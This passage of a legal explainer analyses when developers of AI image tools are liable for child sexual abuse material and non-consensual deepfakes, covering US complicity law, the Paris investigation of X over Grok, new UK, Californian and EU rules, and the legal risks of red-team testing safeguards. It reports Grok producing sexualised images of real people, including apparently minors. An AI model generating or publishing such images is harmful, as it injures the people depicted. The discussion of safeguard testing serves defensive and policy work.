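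If Oxcombe's managers had told moderators to close such reports without opening them, because they believed most were true and did not want to find out, a court could find wilful blindness. If the moderator knew about the user and a separate sales team was keen to keep big customers, the court might combine what they knew, as in the Bank of New England case. Courts have been much more reluctant to combine one employee's knowledge with another's motive to create a criminal intent that nobody had.

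**Tarnley** advertises the prohibited use. It promises on its website that the editor will undress anyone of any age, and its support staff help customers whose requests fail. The Court found the same stimulation and instigation in *Direct Sales*. Tarnley is probably guilty of aiding its users' crimes, even though it doesn't know the users' names, because it set out to bring about crimes of this kind. If its advertisements include sample pictures of children, it could also be directly guilty of distributing them.

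Tarnley's advertisements are evidence of both knowledge and intent, so wilful blindness hardly matters in its case. The company could try to blame a rogue marketing employee, but the employee was trying to attract customers for Tarnley.

A real company's purpose is rarely this clear. In its suit over Grok, Virginia claims that the companies saw a market opportunity in sexualised pictures of real people, including children, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a WIRED report. If Virginia proved this, xAI would look less like Fernhill and more like Tarnley. Virginia's and Oregon's complaints also quote safety instructions telling the system to presume good faith and stating that "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily refer to a minor. These instructions are weaker evidence of purpose, because they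 could reflect either indifference to children's safety or a clumsy attempt to reduce false alarms for words that people also use about adults.

### The duty to report CSAM

Oxcombe's moderator also triggered a separate duty to report. Under section 2258A of the same title of the U.S. Code, an online service that gains actual knowledge of apparent CSAM must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. A service that knowingly and wilfully fails to do so can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it has fewer. For a second failure, the larger service can be fined up to $1 million.

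The reporting duty covers realistic generated pictures as well as photographs, but the list of offences that trigger it omits section 1466A. A service may therefore have no legal duty to report an obscene cartoon, though it can choose to.

The statute expressly does not require services to search for CSAM, and constructive knowledge does not trigger the duty to report it. A company that never searches will therefore have fewer pictures to report than one that scans every upload. The developer of an open-weight model normally has nothing to report about what people make on their own computers.

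The law also lets the company decide most of what a report contains, including whether to identify the user. Even if Oregon is right that most of xAI's reports were too incomplete to act on, xAI may have complied with the reporting statute. This may help explain why the states are relying on other laws.

Each report also creates a dated record of what the company knew. If Oxcombe had reported the user and then left the account open, it would have met its duty to report, but when the next picture appeared, it could hardly have denied knowing about the user.

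### The Paris investigation of X and Grok

French prosecutors are pursuing similar questions under a broader law of complicity. The Paris public prosecutor's office began investigating X after receiving two reports about X's algorithm on 12 January 2025 (Parquet de Paris, 2026). It widened the investigation after further reports that Grok had spread sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial, which is a crime in France.

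On 3 February 2026 investigators searched X's Paris offices. According to DDG, a French law firm, they were looking for data on content moderation, technical information about X's algorithms, material about Grok, and internal documents on how the company made decisions. The internal documents could matter most for the claims about Grok, because the public evidence of what Grok did doesn't show what managers knew.

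Prosecutors also summoned Elon Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive until July 2025, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X* (Turki, 2026) reports that Musk did not appear. Yaccarino did not appear either, according to Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk*, and prosecutors said the absences would not stop the investigation.

The U.S. Justice Department has refused to help the prosecutors, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). Fortune also reports that the prosecutors suggested to American authorities that somebody might have orchestrated the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a planned stock-market listing. Proof of that would show purpose as well as knowledge, but the prosecutors have presented it only as a possibility.

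On 6 May the prosecutor's office opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. Parquet de Paris lists nine groups of suspected offences, several of which concern personal data, the algorithm or other matters unrelated to pictures. Two bear directly on Grok's images:

- complicity in possessing CSAM and in distributing it as part of an organised group;
- distributing sexual montages or AI-generated content that shows a person who has not consented.

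The list describes only the first of these as complicity. Under the second, the suspects are possible distributors themselves, which fits the way Grok's account posts pictures publicly on X. French law defines this offence more broadly than the TAKE IT DOWN Act does, because showing a sexual deepfake to a single third party can be enough. The penalty rises to three years in prison and a €75,000 fine for distribution through a public online service. Prosecutors still have to prove intent, as they do for most serious offences in France.

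### Complicity in French law

Under article 121-7 of the French Penal Code, an accomplice is someone who knowingly helps to prepare or carry out a serious offence. Someone who provokes the offence or gives instructions for committing it is also an accomplice. The help usually has to be an act, not merely a failure to prevent the crime.

French courts can infer complicity from knowledge more readily than the recent American decisions suggest. In the best-known example, the Syrian subsidiary of Lafarge, a French cement company, allegedly paid millions of dollars to armed groups, including the Islamic State, to keep a factory open. In 2021 France's highest criminal court held that Lafarge could be an accomplice to crimes against humanity even if its motive was commercial and it did not share the Islamic State's aims. It was enough that the company knew the group was committing or about to commit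 such crimes and gave help that made them easier to commit.

On that reasoning, Oxcombe would face a greater legal risk in Paris than in New York, because it knew what the user was doing and its editor made every later picture. Fernhill would have a stronger defence, because it knew of no particular crime and most of its customers were doing nothing wrong. The court in the Lafarge case stressed that the money had gone to an organisation with an exclusively criminal purpose, which the users of an ordinary image editor don't have.

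A French prosecutor may find it harder to hold the company responsible, though. Under French law, a company is liable only for offences that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf. An ordinary moderator's knowledge would not normally be enough, whereas in the United States it could be. This may be one reason why the investigators wanted X's internal documents and summoned the people who ran the company.

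X has denied any wrongdoing and called the search "staged", and Musk called it a political attack (Hendrix, *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*, 2026). Prosecutors have asked the judges to place X Corp., X.AI Holdings, xAI, Musk and Yaccarino under formal investigation. A judge can do this only if there is serious or consistent evidence that the suspect took part in an offence, and can still drop the case later. If the suspects don't come to Paris, a warrant could have the same effect (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026).

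The judges had apparently not taken that step against Musk by 28 August, when Noude reported that Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was calling for it in a book due out the following week.

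## Laws on the makers of image tools and the right to test them

To convict a developer of helping a user, a prosecutor has to prove that the user committed a crime and usually that the developer wanted to help. Lawmakers in Britain, the United States and the European Union have begun to avoid both requirements by regulating the tool itself. Some of their rules depend on what a company built the tool for, and others on what the company knew or how hard it tried to prevent abuse.

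### Purpose

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, creates two offences for people who make or supply image tools. One concerns child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and the other "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photo of someone into a realistic nude.

Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply any "thing" built or altered "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" abuse images of children. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence could cover altered model weights as well as an app. The maximum sentence is five years, and the prosecutor doesn't have to show that anyone has used the tool. The section was still not in force in late August 2026.

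An ordinary image generator isn't made to create child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even if its safeguards are poor. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes the target as models optimised to create CSAM. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it further on abuse images has adapted it for that use, but the company that published the original model probably has not.

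Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, on nudification tools, has been in force since 29 June. Anyone who makes, adapts or supplies a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images" can be imprisoned for up to three years. Such an image looks like a photo or film of a real adult in an intimate state, which in English law can include wearing only underwear. The test is whether "a reasonable person" would consider that the company supplied the tool for this use, whatever the company says its purpose is. Tarnley, the invented company that advertises an undressing tool, couldn't escape liability by adding a line to its website about artistic use. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police guidance on the offence.

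Under both sections, a director or manager who consents to the company's offence is guilty too. Both also apply to British companies acting abroad, but not to foreign companies in the same way. To convict an American developer, a prosecutor would probably have to show that supplying users in England or Wales counted as an act done there.

California's law is civil, so violators face damages and penalties but not prison. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (AB 621, 2025) defines a "deepfake pornography service" as one "the primary purpose of which is to create digitized sexually explicit material". The bill took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amendment to Section 1708.86 of the California Civil Code*. The operator of such a service is presumed to know that the person in a picture did not consent, unless the operator can produce that person's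 express written consent, and telling users not to make such pictures is no defence.

A general image editor falls outside that definition, however weak its safeguards are. Even if most of its pictures in some month were sexual, its owner could argue that what users did with it was not its primary purpose. But other parts of AB 621 apply whatever a tool's primary purpose is. A company is liable if it creates a sexually explicit picture of someone and intentionally makes it public when it should have known that the person did not consent. That could apply to a chatbot that posts its pictures on a social network, as Grok does on X, if the picture shows nudity or sexual conduct.

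### Knowledge and notice

Many nudification apps depend on other companies for computing, payments or the image model. Under AB 621, victims and public prosecutors can put those companies on notice.

Suppose Tarnley's app sends its requests to a model that Fernhill hosts. A woman emails Fernhill evidence that Tarnley is making illegal pictures. Her email names Tarnley, describes what Fernhill does for it and gives her contact details. Fernhill then has 30 days to take "all necessary steps" to stop serving Tarnley. If it doesn't, the law presumes that it has knowingly facilitated or recklessly aided Tarnley's conduct. A prosecutor can sue for $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if Fernhill acted with malice.

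The 30 days start when Fernhill receives the evidence. If its website prominently displays a customer-service address, the woman has to write there, and Fernhill can't delay the deadline by leaving her email unread. In an ordinary negligence case, she would have to argue that a reasonable company would have read the email, but this statute makes that argument largely unnecessary.

The presumption covers only services that keep a deepfake pornography service running, so a complaint about one of Fernhill's own users would not start the 30 days. It would only be evidence of what Fernhill knew. The developer of an open-weight model may have nothing to stop providing, because Tarnley can run its copy without further help. AB 621 also exempts conduct that Section 230 protects, so the dispute over whether a developer helped to create the picture could still arise.

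Britain's CSAM tool offence gives a defence of lack of knowledge to people charged with possessing or supplying a tool, but not to those who made or adapted it. To use the defence, the accused must prove that they did not know what the tool was and "did not have cause to suspect", which means disproving constructive as well as actual knowledge.

A website where users share models gets more protection. It does not commit either British offence by storing a user's model if it did not know what the model was at the time of upload and removed the model promptly after finding out. A report from a child-protection charity could therefore end that protection for one model without affecting it for thousands of others.

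### Reasonable measures

The British nudification offence also depends on safeguards. Its definition of a prohibited tool doesn't mention consent, so it could cover a service that sells realistic nude pictures only to adults who upload photos of themselves. The owner would then have to prove that it "took all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the service on someone who had not agreed. Leaving out even one cheap and effective check could lose the owner that defence.

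For a general-purpose generator, the harder question is whether the offence applies at all. An editor that blocks nudity but misses 1% of requests is hard to describe as supplied for nudification, while one with a nude mode that accepts uploaded photos comes much closer to fitting that description. The reasonable person has to consider "all the circumstances", which could include months of complaints that the company ignored.

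In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to add a prohibition to the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It bars companies from putting a system on the EU market for the purpose of producing child sexual abuse material, or of showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their consent. It also bars them from putting a system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such output. The deal gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. A company that breaks one of the Act's prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

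This rule covers a general-purpose generator with weak safeguards, even if the developer's purpose is innocent. The developer's knowledge matters only as evidence of which measures would have been reasonable. Pictures of people in bikinis, which made up much of the output that caused the Grok scandal, may fall outside the rule because they don't show intimate parts. Open-weight developers can't rely on the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems, because it doesn't extend to prohibited practices. They might argue that weights alone are a model and not yet a system, since the Act treats the two separately.

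Minnesota's nudification law grew out of a 2025 state senate bill. As introduced, the bill barred anyone who owned or controlled a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person. It had no purpose test, no requirement of knowledge and no defence for a company that had taken reasonable care. The attorney general could seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

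Under that wording, a general-purpose generator with excellent safeguards would break the law the first time it let through one realistic nude. A company whose filter misses 0.01% of such images could face the same penalty for that picture as a company with no filter. The wording makes it easy to sue a nudification app, whose owner can't object that the rule is too strict. The rule is much harder to defend when applied to an image editor with millions of ordinary users, and the editor's developer would probably raise Section 230 and the First Amendment.

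| Rule | What makes a company liable | Does it cover a general-purpose generator with weak safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| UK, CSAM tools | Making or adapting a tool for CSAM, or supplying one with cause to suspect what it is | Probably not, unless someone adapts it |
| UK, nudification tools | Supplying a tool for that use, as a reasonable person would see it, without taking all reasonable steps | Only if its features, marketing or history point to that use |
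| California | Running a service with that primary purpose, or continuing to support one for 30 days after notice | Not by itself, but possibly if it publishes the pictures or powers such a service |
| Minnesota, as introduced | Letting users nudify a picture | Yes, and one with strong safeguards too |
| EU | Selling a system for that purpose or without reasonable measures | Yes |

### Why testing for CSAM can be a crime

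A company that has to take reasonable measures needs to find out whether they work. For sexual pictures of adults, it can test this directly by recruiting consenting adults, uploading their photos and counting how many prohibited pictures the tool produces, much as Reuters' reporters did with Grok. The same kind of test for CSAM would create an illegal picture each time the safeguards failed.

Suppose Fernhill wants to show that its miss rate for CSAM is below 0.1%. To be 95% confident, it would need about 3,000 requests with no failures. If the true rate is 1%, the same test would create about 30 illegal pictures. Its testers would also have requested and viewed those pictures, so they would have the knowledge that is usually missing when software makes a picture nobody at the company sees.

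American law has no general exception for testing. Producing an obscene picture of a minor carries at least five years in prison under the statute that prosecutors are using against Steven Anderegg, even if the child doesn't exist. Merely possessing CSAM is also a crime. The law does provide some defences, but they suit a tester badly:

- A person who possesses fewer than three images has a defence after promptly destroying them or reporting them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. This covers possession, not production, and a useful test would soon exceed the limit.
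- A defendant charged under the main CSAM statute can argue that no real child was used to make the picture. That defence isn't available if the picture shows an identifiable child, and it doesn't apply to the separate offence of producing obscene pictures. It is also open to argument whether a model trained on photos of real children "used" them.
- Online services have some legal protection when they report CSAM and preserve it for investigators. That protects what they do with material they find, and it would be a stretch to apply it to material they set out to make.

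The August ruling in Anderegg's favour would hardly help either, because it concerned possession at home, not in a company's test laboratory.

A prosecutor might well decide not to charge a careful safety researcher, but the researcher and everyone who handles the results have to rely on that decision.

British law created the same difficulty. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explains that testers risked committing an offence if they inadvertently produced criminal pictures while checking a product. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, reports in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that most companies have therefore used "indirect and imperfect methods".

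### What developers can test instead

A developer can lawfully test separately whether its model draws explicit pictures of adults and whether it draws clothed children in ordinary scenes. If it does both, the developer should assume it may be able to combine them. Creţu and colleagues' experiment with children wearing glasses used a harmless combination for the same reason. Such tests can reveal a danger, but they can't give a miss rate for CSAM.

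A developer can also test its prompt filter with the image model disconnected, so any request that gets through produces no picture. If 3% of the prohibited requests pass the filter, at most 3% could have led to prohibited pictures. The true figure depends on what the model would have drawn and whether the output classifier would have caught it. The test can't find harmless-looking requests that lead to prohibited pictures, because nobody would have thought to include them.

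A developer can test an output classifier by working with an organisation that is allowed to hold abuse images, as OpenAI did with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. This measures how well the classifier recognises existing images. A new image generator may produce images that look different, and the only direct way to check whether the classifier recognises them is to generate some.

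The developer can therefore learn something about each safeguard without seeing them all work together. Separate tests can't show whether the safeguards fail on the same requests, so the combined miss rate is uncertain.

AISI and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn have also published a protocol for developers and for sites that distribute models. It recommends ways to reduce the risk without direct testing, such as monitoring and access controls, but lists reliably detecting CSAM in training data and generated images as an unsolved problem.

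### Britain's authorised testers

The British government's approach is to let selected organisations make prohibited images for testing. Under section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a minister can authorise people to test technology and can create defences for them by regulation. They may investigate whether someone made or adapted a tool to produce prohibited material, or test whether an ordinary tool can produce it. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it and withdraw it. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) adds that Parliament must approve the regulations before they take effect, and that the regulations could make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine.

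The power to make these regulations came into force on 29 June 2026, but a tester is protected only if the regulations have been made, the tester has an authorisation, and the test stays within its conditions.

The scheme covers more than its publicity suggested. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, focused on CSAM and named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. In *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to another member of the House of Lords, Hanson (2025) described amendments that also covered extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The final list of offences includes creating a fake intimate picture of an adult without consent, and making or adapting a CSAM tool. The tool offence matters because a thorough tester may want to train a model further to see whether its safeguards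 survive.

The list leaves out the equivalent offence for nudification tools. An authorised tester who trained a model further to see whether it could undress people might therefore have to argue that no reasonable person would think they had adapted the model for that use, or rely on the offence's own defence for acts done to prevent crime. Ministers can add the offence to the list.

Supporters of the scheme argued in the Lords that developers could find weaknesses and "design out harmful outputs" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations, and plans to work with the Home Office on conditions that stop the images from leaking and protect the people who view them. Some campaigners thought the plan did not go far enough, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with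 tougher testing*. Section 111 permits testing but doesn't require it, so a developer that would rather not know about its tool's weaknesses can decline to apply.

A British authorisation also doesn't bind American prosecutors. A developer that ran the test on its own servers in California could have a complete defence in Britain but none in the United States. It might instead have to send the model to a British tester and receive only a description of the failures. AISI also points out that tests before release can't prevent people from adapting open-weight models afterwards.

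### Safe harbour proposals in the United States

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. American proposals for safe harbours differ in whom they would protect and from what.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, asks AI companies to promise not to sue, or close the accounts of, independent researchers who test their systems in good faith. Such a promise would help a researcher who wants to measure how often a generator produces NCII using photos of volunteers. It would do little for CSAM tests, because a company can give up its own claims but can't prevent a prosecution.

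The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a Senate bill introduced by John Cornyn and Andy Kim in 2025, concerns an earlier stage, the collection of training data. It would encourage developers to search their data for known CSAM and give limited protection from liability to those that follow federal guidance. That would address the problem exposed by LAION-5B. But a model trained on clean data may still be able to combine children with adult sexual content, and the bill is not designed to let anyone test for this by generating images.

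Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, has argued for legal protection that would cover the tests themselves. Congress would have to decide who qualifies, how testers must store and destroy the images, and whether they may use photos of real children. Testers don't need such photos to learn whether a model can generate images of imaginary children. Congress would also have to decide whether to override state law, because otherwise a tester with a federal defence could still face charges in a state with its own CSAM statute.

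The Justice Department could do part of this without Congress. In 2022 it told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer-hacking law. A similar policy for CSAM tests would reassure developers, but a later administration could withdraw it, and it would not bind the states. These safe harbours are still proposals, so none gives a tester a defence in court.

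### Do test results create liability?

Some developers may have a different reason to avoid testing, which also applies to NCII. A company that has never measured its miss rate can say it didn't know the rate. Once an engineer writes the rate in a report, a court can order the company to hand the report over, and a claimant can use it as proof that the company knew. That proof could decide a claim under Oregon's rule on undisclosed defects or a demand for punitive damages in California. On this view, a cautious lawyer should advise the company not to test.

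Having lawyers commission the tests keeps only some of the information confidential. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that employees' communications with their company's lawyers can be confidential, but that the underlying facts are not. An engineer who told a lawyer that the filter missed 4% of requests can still be asked under oath what share it missed.

Another weakness of the argument is that cancelling a test to avoid confirming a strong suspicion can be wilful blindness, which the law usually treats as knowledge. A memo recommending the cancellation would be excellent evidence against the company, if a claimant could obtain it. But wilful blindness doesn't cover companies that skipped the test to save money or that sincerely thought their filters worked.

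A company that doesn't test its image generator can still be liable for negligence, which depends on what a reasonable developer would have known. A reasonable developer would have tested the generator, so failing to test doesn't defeat the claim and may even be the carelessness that the claimant has to prove. Ignorance hurts a company even more under rules that require reasonable measures. For example, a company charged under Britain's nudification law has to prove that it took all reasonable steps, and it will find that difficult without any record of whether those steps worked.

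Test results are also unlikely to make a developer guilty of aiding its users' crimes, because a miss rate gives it only general knowledge of misuse.

The same report can also help the defence. Suppose Fernhill finds in March that its editor misses 4% of sexual edits. It changes the filter, measures 0.5% in May and releases the editor in June. In July a user makes a sexual picture of a colleague. The reports prove that Fernhill knew about the remaining 0.5%, but also that it had cut the failure rate by seven-eighths. The colleague would have to identify a further precaution that was worth its cost. Without testing, Fernhill would have had no evidence of care, and its editor would probably still have missed 4%.

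### When a company finds a flaw and leaves it

Now suppose that Fernhill measured the 4%, knew of an inexpensive fix and released the editor without it, while a competitor released an equally bad editor and never tested it. Both companies were negligent, but Fernhill's own report shows that it consciously disregarded the danger. In California, that could mean punitive damages for Fernhill but not for the competitor.

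AB 621 makes a similar distinction. It limits statutory damages to $50,000, or $250,000 if there was malice, which can include despicable conduct by a company that is "aware of the probable harmful consequences" and deliberately fails to avoid them. For ten victims with one picture each, the maximum would be $500,000 without malice and $2.5 million with it.

The argument against testing therefore holds for a company that doesn't intend to act on the results, because it pays for the test and then pays more in court because it tested. A duty to test, like the British and European legal requirements to assess risk, removes the advantage of not knowing. Where no such duty exists, a company with little money to fix problems still has some reason to avoid testing.

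Even a company that wants to fix its safeguards can face legal risk, because a fix may take months and the company is meanwhile offering an editor it knows to be faulty. The developer of a hosted service can switch off the dangerous feature while working on the fix, and a court may ask why it didn't. Someone who has released the model's weights can't switch the feature off, so they benefit much more from testing before release than after it.

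The burden of a fix may also outweigh the harm it would prevent, for example because it would block millions of harmless edits. Under Learned Hand's formula, leaving such a flaw in place is not negligent. But the company will have a document showing that it knew people would be hurt and decided against a repair, and Ford's experience with the Pinto suggests that a jury might react harshly.

Britain's scheme for authorised testers can protect them from prosecution for the images they make, but nothing in section 111 prevents their findings from being used as evidence in a civil case. If an authorised tester reports that a model can produce CSAM and the developer releases the model unchanged, a victim could use that report to show what the developer knew.
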